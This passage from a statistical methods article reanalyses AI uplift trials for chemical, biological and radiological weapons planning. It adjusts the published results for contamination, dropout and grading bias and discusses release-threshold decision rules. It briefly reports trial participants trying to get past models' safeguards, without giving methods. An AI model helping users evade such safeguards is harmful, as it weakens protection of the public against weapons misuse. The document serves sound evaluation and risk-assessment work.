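| Errors in recording vaccination | 12.57 | 5.69 to 27.9 |
| Unequal detection of narcolepsy | 5.48 | 2.33 to 13.15 |
| Confounding by age | 17.7 | 8.0 to 39.3 |
| Confounding by medical risk group | 11.84 | 5.34 to 26.23 |
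| Confounding by influenza infection | 10.87 | 4.89 to 24.16 |

Correcting only for age would make the original result look too low, while correcting only for detection would make it look more than twice as high as it should be. In this case, the separate corrections can be multiplied. Applying all five factors to the starting value of 12.67 gives 6.09, almost exactly the joint result.

The same analysis covers a French case–control study with an initial odds ratio of 5.12. Correcting for selection bias alone lowered it to 1.94, with an interval of 0.90 to 4.26 that includes 1, the value for no effect. Also correcting for errors in recording vaccination raised it to 2.26, with an interval of 1.04 to 5.02 that excludes 1, so the second correction changed the conclusion about statistical significance.

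Separate corrections don't always combine so simply. Wijesuriya and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 datasets of 2,000 children each, modelled on their study of breastfeeding and asthma. The true risk ratio was 0.51. The simulated data had an unmeasured confounder, errors in both breastfeeding and asthma records, missing outcomes and an unrepresentative sample. The researchers corrected for these biases one at a time and all together.

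| Correction | Average log risk ratio (truth: −0.67) | Error relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.32 | 53% |
| Unmeasured confounder only | −0.31 | 53% |
| Breastfeeding records only | −0.27 | 60% |
| Asthma records only | 2.60 | 489% |
| Missing outcomes only | −0.31 | 53% |
| Unrepresentative sample only | −0.34 | 50% |
| All together | −0.70 | 5% |

Adding up the five separate corrections would give a log risk ratio of about 2.65, which means that breastfeeding multiplies the risk of asthma by 14, when in the simulation it actually halves the risk. Nearly all of this comes from the correction for asthma records. About 10% of the simulated children had asthma, and the records had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 90%, so false positives outnumbered true ones. Correcting such poor records while leaving the breastfeeding data uncorrected gave very unstable results.

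A partial correction can also create false confidence. Correcting only the breastfeeding records reduced the standard error of the estimates from 0.50 to 0.24 but moved their average further from the true value. The 95% intervals then contained the true value only 63% of the time. The joint correction also reduced the standard error, to 0.36, and its intervals contained the true value 92% of the time. An adjusted interval can therefore be justifiably narrower than the original, even on the log scale, because the correction adds information that the main data lacked.

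The test favoured the joint method by giving it the right models and parameter values, which analysts don't have in practice. In the real breastfeeding data, all the approaches gave similar answers. The case for a joint correction is strongest when the errors are large and affect one another, as would happen in a misuse study that relied on an unreliable classifier and an unrepresentative set of accounts.

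### Correcting for all the biases simultaneously

Correcting step by step requires the analyst to know the order in which the biases arose. The simultaneous method that Wijesuriya and colleagues use avoids this. It treats the complete, correct data as the recorded data multiplied by an adjustment factor. For an uplift trial with contamination, grading error, unrepresentative volunteers and dropout, the factor for each participant would be

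P(true AI use) × P(true success) / [P(volunteering) × P(staying)],

where each probability depends on what the trial recorded about that person. The analyst writes a small regression model for each of the four probabilities. The coefficients of those models are the bias parameters.

The analysis then has three steps.

1. **Impute the true values.** For each control, the computer decides at random whether that person really used AI, with a probability that depends on their survey answer and results. It then does the same for whether each recorded success or failure was real.
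2. **Weight for selection.** Each person counts in inverse proportion to the chance that someone like them would be in the data. If that kind of person had a 20% chance of volunteering and an 80% chance of staying, each one counts 1 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25 times.
3. **Estimate the effect.** The analyst runs a weighted regression of true success on true AI use.

The computer repeats all three steps with new draws of the bias parameters. To include chance error, it also resamples the participants each time (bootstrapping). Wijesuriya and colleagues used 1,000 draws and 1,000 bootstrap samples for the breastfeeding data. In earlier simulations, this method performed about as well as correcting the biases step by step in their true order, at least in fairly simple situations.

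The method would need each participant's records from the Active Site trial, whereas the log-scale calculation needs only the published odds ratio. It would also estimate the effect of using AI rather than the effect of having access to it. Randomisation doesn't protect that estimate from confounding, so an analyst would need to adjust for anything that influenced both secret AI use and success. The analyst would still have to use judgement to set the transport correction for motive.

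### Full Bayesian analysis

Unlike a Monte Carlo analysis, a Bayesian one gives less weight to parameter values that fit the data badly.

Nine of the 153 people in the Active Site trial reached the primary endpoint. Suppose an analyst knew so little about the tests that any false-positive rate between 0% and 20% seemed equally plausible. A rate of 15% would be expected to produce about 23 false successes, far more than the nine recorded, so a Bayesian analysis would give that rate almost no weight. A Monte Carlo analysis would draw rates of 15% or more a quarter of the time, and for those draws the correction would give a negative success rate in both arms. Discarding the impossible results helps, but it still leaves too much weight on rates that are possible but unlikely given the data.

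Kawabata, Major-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random*, compared Monte Carlo and Bayesian bias analysis on simulated data modelled on UK Biobank, a large British health study. Most participants' outcomes were missing, and whether an outcome was missing depended on its value, much as participants who are failing may be more likely to leave a trial. The 95% intervals from conventional methods contained the true value only 7% to 48% of the time. Monte Carlo analysis worked as well as Bayesian analysis when the information about the bias parameter was reasonably accurate and precise. When that information was very vague, Bayesian analysis removed most of the bias, but Monte Carlo analysis did no better than the conventional methods.

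A very wide distribution is therefore not always the cautious choice in a Monte Carlo analysis. Kawabata and colleagues also found that multiple imputation, a standard method for filling in missing data, became more biased when they added variables that predicted both the outcomes and who was missing. In an uplift trial, progress through intermediate steps would be such a variable, and adding it might make the estimate worse if dropout also depended on the final result.

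Gerlach-Wood and colleagues point out that a 95% simulation interval, unlike a Bayesian credible interval, can't necessarily be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true effect. This difference doesn't matter in the worked example, because the published odds ratio contains no information about how large the biases were, and a Bayesian analysis with a very vague prior for AI's effect would give the same numbers.

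Researchers have mostly used both methods in observational studies. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* used simulation on a randomised trial of screening for osteoarthritis, and noted that the existing literature had applied these methods only to observational studies.

### Software

A spreadsheet is enough for the log-scale calculation. For corrections that act on counts, the R package episensr handles misclassification, selection bias and confounding, and can pass the corrected table from one step to the next. Another R package, multibias, adjusts for several biases simultaneously. Wijesuriya and colleagues published the code for their breastfeeding analysis and simulations, and Kawabata and colleagues provide code for both of their approaches in R and Stata, a commercial statistics program.

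Kawabata and colleagues used JAGS, a program that samples from Bayesian models, for a full Bayesian analysis, running it through the R package jagsUI. Hong and colleagues fitted Bayesian models of the Active Site results with the R package brms. Those models account for chance and for differences between tasks and participants, but not for bias, so an analyst would have to add the bias parameters.

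The choice of tools is limited. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues found 17 tools for measurement error, in R, Stata and on the web, but few that handle misclassification between categories, such as success and failure. They also note that the existing tools often require specialist knowledge, and call for new ones that handle several measurement problems at once. For unmeasured confounding, *Quantitative bias analysis in practice* found no publicly available software published from 2011 to 2021 that let users assign probability distributions to the bias parameters. It suggests this is partly because researchers wrongly believe they need specialist Bayesian software.

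Whatever software they use, analysts should first test their code on simulated data with a known true effect. They can start with a true odds ratio of 2, add known amounts of contamination, dropout and grading error, and check that the program returns a value close to 2. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a correction with the wrong sign, a formula that calculates observed values from true ones instead of the reverse, or steps in the wrong order.

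## How the conclusions of published uplift trials would change

The teams that ran the main uplift trials have not published quantitative bias analyses of them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the statistical methods of eleven studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, including one by the same team for Amazon. The methods range from simple description to hierarchical Bayesian models, and two of the studies have no stated method. None of the eleven used bias analysis. The comparison covers only each team's own analysis, so it doesn't rule out a bias analysis by someone else.

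Analysts can still roughly reassess each trial from its published numbers. They need to know which bias matters most, which way it pushes the result, and how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

### Active Site's main result and its upper bound

Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) for Active Site's primary endpoint. This estimate is based on only nine successes, so its standard error on the log scale is 0.61.

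This example uses the same illustrative bias distributions as the cell culture example, except that the average correction for contamination is zero, because contamination barely changes a ratio this close to 1. The corrected risk ratio is 0.87, with an interval of 0.19 to 3.9. Because there were so few successes, chance accounts for 64% of the total variance, compared with 35% for cell culture.

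The finding of no significant difference therefore would not change. The abstract's claim that AI "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures is less secure, because the trial could easily have missed a substantial increase. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, so it would miss a tripling of the odds about one time in four. If AI made no difference and 6% of each arm succeeded, a trial would need about 250 people per arm to bring its upper limit down to 2.

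The claim that effects above 2.6 are unlikely is based instead on the Bayesian model of all five tasks, which gives a risk ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

Two of the five tasks could not have shown a risk ratio as large as 2.6, however good the AI was. Among controls, 78% passed pipetting and 55% passed cell culture, so the highest possible risk ratios were 1.3 and 1.8. Easy tasks like these lower the average. For the harder tasks, the separate intervals extend to 3.29 for virus production and 4.43 for RNA measurement.

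The bound also depends on who the participants were. If AI's effect on attackers differs from its effect on students by a factor usually between 0.46 and 2.2 (a standard deviation of 0.40 on the log scale), the interval around 1.42 widens to between 0.52 and 3.9. The figure of 2.6 is a reasonable upper bound for the average effect of mid-2025 models on similar novices doing similar tasks, but it is too low for determined attackers or for a single difficult task.

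The evidence that AI helped people get further through the procedures also calls for some caution. Hong and colleagues estimate the probability of a benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI arm led at 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The steps within a task are not independent, because someone who reaches the fifth has also passed the first four.

In virus production, the estimated effect of AI depends on the measure. The risk ratio is 1.54 for success but 0.99 for the intermediate milestone, which ten people reached in each arm. The milestone was supposed to be easier, yet 14 people in the AI arm met the standard for success, four more than reached the milestone. The researchers had lowered that standard, and the two measures test different things, so neither ratio deserves much weight on its own.

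### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Each participant had up to two attempts at the three-day procedure.

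| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 (0.45 to 20) |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 (0.58 to 3.1) |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 (0.41 to 5.4) |

Someone who quoted only the first row could report a threefold uplift. The last row is a better measure of success, because the test found the protein in only five of the seven samples from people who had apparently finished. The other two were false successes, one in each group.

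The main bias probably makes the uplift look too small. Experts helped participants who were stuck, and four people in the control group failed their first attempt, compared with two in the AI group, so the controls had more occasion to receive help before the second attempt. But the intervals are so wide that no plausible correction for this bias would matter much.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift. They argue that such studies should focus on how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance. Some of their observations are useful whatever the true ratio is. For example, in early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

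### Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks

Effects were much larger in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but the abstract's figure of 4.16 "times more accurate" is an odds ratio and needs correcting before any bias analysis. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. Converting the odds ratio and its limits at a baseline of 5% gives a similar risk ratio of 3.6, with an interval of 2.4 to 5.3.

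Biases would need to have inflated the odds ratio by a factor of 2.63, or the risk ratio by a factor of 2.4, to bring the lower limit down to 1. Few of the likely biases could do that. Most of the question sets have fixed answers, so graders have little room to favour fluent prose. If controls secretly used AI, the uplift would look smaller than it is.

Low effort in the control condition could exaggerate the effect. Participants on the written tasks earned no bonus for correct answers, and they knew when they were working without AI. If they scored zero on the questions they gave up on, they would have to have given up on about 59% of the control questions to account for a ratio of 2.4. That is hard to believe, because they had to submit a best guess every half hour.

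The small number of participants is a more serious weakness. The ten participants who alternated between conditions answered six of the eight question sets. One set, Humanity's Last Exam, had 18 questions and is listed with one participant per question, so participants in the two conditions seem to have answered different questions. If the harder questions happened to fall in the control condition, the estimated effect for that set is too large. This is unlikely to explain the overall result, since participants did better with AI in seven of the eight sets.

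The exception was a long virology exercise, in which controls scored 0.58 and people with AI scored 0.53. Both groups had received the scientific paper behind the exercise, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage in finding the right literature. The exercise had only about 15 participants, so chance could also explain the result. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the uplift in the other sets partly measures how quickly AI finds information that a more persistent searcher could also find.

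The study probably understates what AI can do for skilled users. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 0.25 while the models alone scored up to 0.49, so someone who copied the best model's answers would have scored about twice as high.

The conclusion that AI greatly improved novices' answers still holds. Zhang and colleagues suggest more broadly that AI may be lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice. This claim is weaker because their tasks did not test hands-on skill, and they call the effect in physical laboratories an open question.

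They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This treats participants who didn't mention difficulty as having had none. If only half of those who had difficulty wrote about it, the true share with difficulty would be 21%, double the recorded 10.4%.

There is also some reason to doubt the labels. A language model that read the participants' comments without knowing their condition marked 24.7% of the AI group as having been refused by an AI model, but it also marked 22.1% of controls, who were not allowed to use AI. The labeller may have made mistakes, the label may have covered more than refusals by AI models, or some controls may have used AI anyway. Either of the first two would make the related figure for safeguards less reliable, and the third would mean that the main result understates the uplift.

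### The gap between knowledge tests and laboratory work

Comparing the two studies' risk ratios suggests that AI helps novices about 2.5 times as much on a computer as in a laboratory. This estimate uses 3.6 as both the risk ratio and the central estimate for the computer study, and divides it by Active Site's risk ratio of 1.42. Using the computer study's 4.16 instead would give about 2.9, but 4.16 is an odds ratio and shouldn't be compared directly with a risk ratio. Combining the random errors of the two studies gives a range of 1.2 to 5.3, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

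Both studies gave novices some of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. But the studies differ in at least three ways that could create a gap between their results even if laboratory work were no harder for AI to assist with.

First, the room for improvement differs. Controls answered about 5% of the computer-based questions correctly, so a twentyfold uplift was possible in principle. Active Site's easier tasks allowed less than a twofold uplift.

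Second, the studies gave participants different amounts of time. Participants in the computer-based study had at most 13 hours for a task, and often only 90 minutes. Active Site's controls had eight weeks to watch videos and retry after failures. If AI mainly saves time, its advantage will be largest when time is short.

Third, answering a question correctly is different from completing a procedure. A novice with a correct protocol still has to carry it out, and a chatbot's good answer about one step doesn't help if the novice fails at another. This is the part of the gap that matters for deciding whether knowledge tests exaggerate danger, but we cannot separate it from the other parts using these two studies.

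A direct test would give the same novices a written and a physical version of each task, with access to AI assigned at random. Until someone runs such a test, an analyst could use 2.5 as a rough transport correction from knowledge tests to laboratory work. The distribution for this correction should be wider than the range of 1.2 to 5.3, because that range accounts only for random error.

### Anthropic's plan-writing trials

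Plan-writing trials come between these extremes, because participants write a complete plan but nobody carries it out. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 trial found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each condition. Zhang and colleagues say the uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

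With groups this small, the uncertainty depends heavily on how much individual scores vary. If each group had nine people and the standard deviation of their scores was half the group's average, the 95% interval around 2.53 would be about 1.6 to 4.0. If the controls' standard deviation was instead as large as their average, the interval would be 1.2 to 5.3. Both intervals would support some uplift, but they wouldn't establish that it was closer to 2.5 than to 1.7.

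The main bias to check for is graders favouring AI-assisted writing. If they gave AI-assisted plans a quarter more credit than deserved, the uplift ratio would fall from 2.53 to 2.0. The uplift would disappear entirely only if they gave about two and a half times the deserved credit. Participants' lack of practice with AI would have the opposite effect, making the measured ratio too low.

The ratio is also weak evidence about laboratory work. Dividing 2.53 by the rough gap of 2.5 would leave almost no uplift in that work, but the gap comes from different tasks and could be much smaller.

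Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a later trial in more detail. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 working hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus. Graders used a 96-point scale and checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
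|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The average score was reportedly 0.64 of the available points with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.7. The internet group had only six people, so one unusual score could change the ratio a lot. If one of the six had scored 0.10, excluding that person would raise the group's average to 0.42 and lower the ratio to 1.5.

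Anthropic also says it measures uplift relative to the tools of 2023. People searching the internet in 2026 may do better than people did in 2023, in which case the trial understates uplift as Anthropic defines it.

People using Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5, but they had three days in which to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. The shorter schedule or chance could explain the difference, so it doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful.

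Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. For the true average with Mythos Preview to be that low, bias would have to have inflated the failure count by a factor of 2.4. Even the best protocol had two critical failures. The conclusion that the model did not reach this level is therefore fairly secure for people like the participants, working under the same time limit.

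The chance of producing a working protocol matters as well as the average, because an attacker needs only one. None of the 12 people using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. A perfect protocol would still not be enough, since Anthropic notes that even experts find the procedure difficult to carry out.

In another of the card's trials, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophe. Expert graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, but the trial had no control group, so the graders had to imagine what each biologist would have written without AI. Zero out of ten is also compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

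These results soon became dated. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still below its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar danger from misuse of Claude Fable 5. By 1 September, Anthropic had published its *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

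The margin for Mythos Preview is weak evidence about such models. The average number of critical failures fell by about a third between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, from 6.6 to 4.3. Two more reductions of the same proportion would bring it to about 1.8. This projection is crude because the size of the first reduction is uncertain, but it illustrates how a result can be nearly free of bias and still be wrong about the model now in use.

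### Amazon's three-group study

Amazon ran the largest of these trials. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with a little scientific training and asked them to plan attacks in one of the four CBRN domains. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Another planned only without the model, and a third planned with it from the start. Each plan's scores were based on four to six expert ratings, and the experts did not know who had used the model.

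The researchers set a demanding rule for "material uplift". The model had to improve scores on at least one measure by at least 10% of the scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It had to do this both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological domain met the rule.

The revision half of the study lacked a control group that revised its plans without the model. People usually improve their work when they spend another four hours on it. If the extra time alone raised scores by 10% of the scale, the revised plans could meet the rule even if the model contributed nothing. Asking the second group to come back and revise without the model would have fixed this.

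Requiring both kinds of uplift gives some protection, since extra time cannot explain a better plan written from scratch. But if revised plans tend to pass regardless, the finding depends mainly on the comparison of plans written from scratch.

That comparison may have a selection problem in the radiological domain, the one that met the rule. The group with the model had 35 usable plans, while the other two groups had 43 and 42. The groups may have differed in size from the start, but it is also possible that eight people with the model failed to produce a usable plan. Technical experts gave the group's plans an average 28% chance of achieving their immediate aim, and counting the missing eight as zeros would lower this to 23%. A measured uplift of up to 15 percentage points could then fall below the 10-point requirement. Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as only slightly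 above their threshold, so a bias of this size could matter.

The expert ratings contain a lot of measurement error. For biological plans made with the model, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at about 20% for the same plans. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of real danger, but the disagreement does not necessarily bias the comparison between groups, because each panel rated plans from every group.

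Blinding the experts was a strength of the study, and staff also removed phrases that revealed use of the model. The experts could still have recognized its use from the writing style. Time pressure may also have exaggerated the uplift. Participants had six hours on the first day, while a real attacker might have weeks or months, according to the instructions to the experts.

The negative findings in the other domains are easy to overread. "No material uplift" means that the model did not meet a strict rule, and smaller but worrying effects remain possible. If plans' scores on a 0-to-10 measure had a standard deviation of 2 points, the trial, with 45 people using the model, 92 controls and a correction for 25 tests, would have only a 37% chance of detecting a true improvement of 1 point in plans written from scratch. Requiring a matching result for revised plans would usually make detection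 even less likely.

After the study, Amazon added safeguards and tested the model again. Gupta and colleagues say it no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no figures for the retest. A result just above a threshold will often fall below it on a second test by chance alone. Without the sample size and scores, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the safeguards.

### The first trials, in 2024

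Two early trials shaped the debate but are now mainly of historical interest. One, by RAND, compared 15 small teams planning biological attacks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the trial could have missed a large effect, and its models dated from summer 2023.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most, and it was not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests.

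Critics disputed that correction. It protects against false alarms, but in safety research a missed danger may be the worse mistake. If a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, correcting for ten tests lowers that chance to about 50%. Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests across their individual tasks, because they judged that each task measured a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative.

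The choice of significance threshold does not address bias. OpenAI's graders read written answers, so a preference for fluent prose could have created some of the difference between groups. Participants' inexperience with GPT-4 could also have made that difference smaller.

### Which conclusions survive

| Published conclusion | Assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Stands | Bias would have to inflate the odds ratio by 2.63 |
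| No significant difference in completing Active Site's core tasks | Stands | Chance dominates, and the finding claims little |
| Biologists using Mythos Preview stayed short of the notable level (Anthropic) | Stands for that model and time limit | They averaged 4.3 critical failures, against a level of 1.8 |
| Effects above 2.6 are unlikely in laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | Weakens | Holds for the average task and for similar participants, but not for attackers |
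| AI is lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge (Zhang and colleagues) | Weakens | The tasks did not test hands-on skill |
| Claude Opus 4 gave 2.53 times uplift in planning | Weakens | Some uplift is likely, but its size is uncertain with eight to ten people per condition |
| Amazon's model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain | Weakens | Missing plans could reverse the positive finding, and the strict rule could miss real effects elsewhere |
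| The Los Alamos results are consistent with uplift | Weakens | They are equally consistent with none |
| No significant uplift in RAND's and OpenAI's 2024 trials | Weakens | The trials could have missed real effects, and the models are obsolete |
| Amazon's safeguards removed the radiological uplift | Cannot be judged | Amazon has published no figures for the retest |
| Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 found no significant uplift | Cannot be judged | Gupta and colleagues list its statistical methods as not specified |
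| Anthropic's 2025 laboratory study of eight people found no uplift | Cannot be judged | Gupta and colleagues list no statistical methods for it |

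## Reporting the result and using it in a decision

Readers can judge a bias-adjusted estimate only if they can see how the analysts produced it. Lash and colleagues recommend stating the purpose of the bias analysis, giving the equations that link the recorded data to the corrected result, and working through one calculation with real numbers. For each bias parameter, analysts should give the value or distribution, the evidence behind it, and their reasons for rejecting other reasonable choices. If they correct for several biases, they also need to explain the order of the corrections.

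Here is a possible summary for the cell culture task in the Active Site trial, using the illustrative distributions from the worked example.

| Item | Cell culture task |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Effect of access to mid-2025 models on the odds of success within eight weeks, compared with the internet alone, for motivated and better-trained users |
| Conventional odds ratio | 1.79 (0.92 to 3.46) |
| Adjusted for biases within the trial | 1.72 (0.77 to 3.81) |
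| Also adjusted for the change of population | 2.10 (0.69 to 6.42) |
| Source for contamination | Exit survey, in which four of 76 controls admitted using AI |
| Source for dropout | Judgement, informed by attendance records |
| Source for expectations | Judgement |
| Source for transport | Width based on how AI's effect varied with biology experience; mean is a guess |
| Biases left out | Grading error, because machines counted the cells; new models released during the trial, because they arrived late |
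| Most influential parameter | Transport, which supplies about half of the total variance |

The report should give the conventional result next to the adjusted ones so that readers who reject the assumptions can still use it. Lash and colleagues also advise analysts to correct for each bias on its own, which shows how each one changes the result, and to repeat the analysis with different centres and widths for the distributions. If a simulation produced impossible results, such as negative success rates, the report should give the number of draws the analysts discarded. Publishing the code lets other people find mistakes in it.

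### What existing standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria are for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but an appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies. Under STREAM, companies should report a confidence interval or a similar measure, explain which scores would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and say what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

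None of the criteria requires quantitative bias analysis. The appendix advises researchers to describe how they tried to prevent contamination, and suggests discussing how any known cases may have affected the results. It doesn't call for an estimate of the effect. A company could therefore meet the whole standard while reporting an interval that assumes no bias.

Some of the criteria would still provide useful data. For example, companies should report how often human graders agree with each other. But high agreement doesn't mean the grades are accurate, because two graders who both favour fluent prose can make the same mistakes.

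*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines for trials, and none of them mentions quantitative bias analysis either. One recommends robustness checks, such as trying other statistical models or other ways of handling missing data. These checks mostly reuse the recorded data, so they could miss a bias that doesn't show up there, such as AI use that control participants denied. Another guideline is closer to bias analysis because it recommends tracking who actually used AI and, as a secondary analysis, estimating the effect among people who complied with their assignment.

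The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold, p < 0.005, for new claims about AI's effects. For cell culture, the corresponding 99.5% confidence interval is 0.69 to 4.60, a little like the bias-adjusted interval. But with ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the 99.5% interval would be 1.33 to 2.41, far narrower than the bias-adjusted interval for a trial of that size.

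### Withholding details for security

Researchers sometimes can't publish their tasks or scoring rules because these might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving out such details, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

A company can publish most of a bias analysis. Publishing the number of controls who used AI, the number of participants who dropped out and the graders' error rates would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. If the evidence for a parameter is itself sensitive, the company can publish the combined effect of the corrections it is withholding. For example, it could report that two undisclosed biases together multiply the odds ratio by 0.90, with a 95% range of 0.58 to 1.40. Readers could use that range in their own calculations or replace it with a wider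 one.

The independent body should then rerun the code with the secret evidence and say whether it finds the ranges reasonable. If it confirmed only that the company had done an analysis, readers still could not judge the result.

### The probability of passing a threshold

Suppose a company wants to add a safeguard if AI at least triples the odds of success at cell culture. For people with the control arm's 55% success rate, tripling the odds would mean a success rate of 79%. To find the probability that the true odds ratio is above 3, the analyst measures how many standard errors separate the estimate from the threshold on the log scale. With random error alone, this is

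(log 3 − 0.581) / 0.337 = 1.54,

and 6% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.54 standard errors above its mean.

| Sources of error included | Odds ratio | Standard error (log scale) | Probability that it exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 1.79 | 0.337 | 6% |
| Chance and biases within the trial | 1.72 | 0.407 | 9% |
| The above and the change of population | 2.10 | 0.570 | 27% |

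Now suppose that passing the threshold would lead to 100 units of harm that the safeguard could prevent, and that the safeguard costs 15 units. Without the safeguard, the expected harm is 6, 9 or 27 units, depending on which errors the analyst includes. The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability of passing the threshold is above 15%, so the company should add it if it uses the estimate in the third row of the table (27%) and wait if it uses either of the first two (6% and 9%).

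The probability rises in the last row both because the estimate is higher and because the distribution is wider. If the average transport correction were zero, the estimate would stay at 1.72 and only the width would change. The probability would then be 16%, still just enough to justify the safeguard. Knowing less about attackers makes the very large effects that cause the harm more plausible.

This happens only when the threshold is above the estimate. With the same zero-average correction, the probability that the odds ratio exceeds 1.5 would fall from 63% to 59%, because widening the distribution also makes very small effects more plausible.

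Removing one correction at a time shows which assumptions matter to the decision.

| Correction removed | Probability that the odds ratio exceeds 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Contamination | 23% |
| Dropout | 25% |
| Expectations | 32% |
| Transport | 9% |

The transport correction is the only one whose removal brings the probability below 15%. If the correction's standard deviation stays at 0.40, the probability is 15% when the analyst expects AI's odds ratio to be about 3% lower for attackers than for students. So the company should act if it thinks attackers gain about as much from AI as students do, and wait if it thinks they gain clearly less. A mean of −0.20 for the transport correction is also defensible and would give a probability of 9%.

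These calculations also treat all possible effects as equally plausible before the trial. Suppose someone had been 95% sure beforehand that the odds ratio for attackers was between 0.25 and 4, with no effect as their central guess. Combining that belief with the fully adjusted result gives a threshold probability of only 7%. A report that includes threshold probabilities should therefore state what the analyst assumed about the effect before seeing the data.

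### Three decision rules

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon all have frameworks that tie model release to risk thresholds. Gupta and colleagues point out that the companies differ substantially in how they define and test those thresholds. The effect of a wider interval on a decision depends on the rule the company follows.

One rule is to **act only if harm is shown**. Amazon's study used a version of this rule, counting an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues read most companies' frameworks as requiring uplift that is both significant and large enough to matter. Under this rule, a wider interval makes action less likely.

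The rule makes sense when acting is expensive and the evidence is weak. Lash and colleagues give the example of studies in the early 2000s that linked magnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia, with a pooled interval for the relative risk of about 1.3 to 2.3. Some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. Bias analysis produced intervals that easily included a relative risk of 1, meaning no effect, so Lash and colleagues think the pooled result deserved less weight in that decision.

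If the rule is to act unless harm is ruled out, a wider interval makes action more likely. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model had passed its threshold. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company agrees in advance that a benchmark score below 60%, the average for human novices, would be strong evidence against a dangerous capability.

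A decision-maker can **weigh expected losses**, as in the calculation with the 15-unit safeguard. Wider uncertainty can favour either choice, depending on whether the threshold is above or below the estimate and how large the loss from a mistake in each direction would be.

In the actual cell culture data, the interval includes both 1 and 3 with or without the bias corrections, so bias analysis would change the decision only under the expected-loss rule. A trial with ten times as many participants and the same success rates shows the differences more clearly.

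| Rule | Conventional interval (1.45 to 2.20) | Bias-adjusted interval (0.83 to 5.29) |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if the lower limit is above 1 | Act | Wait |
| Act unless the upper limit is below 3 | Wait | Act |
| Act if the probability of exceeding 3 is above 15% | Wait (almost 0%) | Act (22%) |

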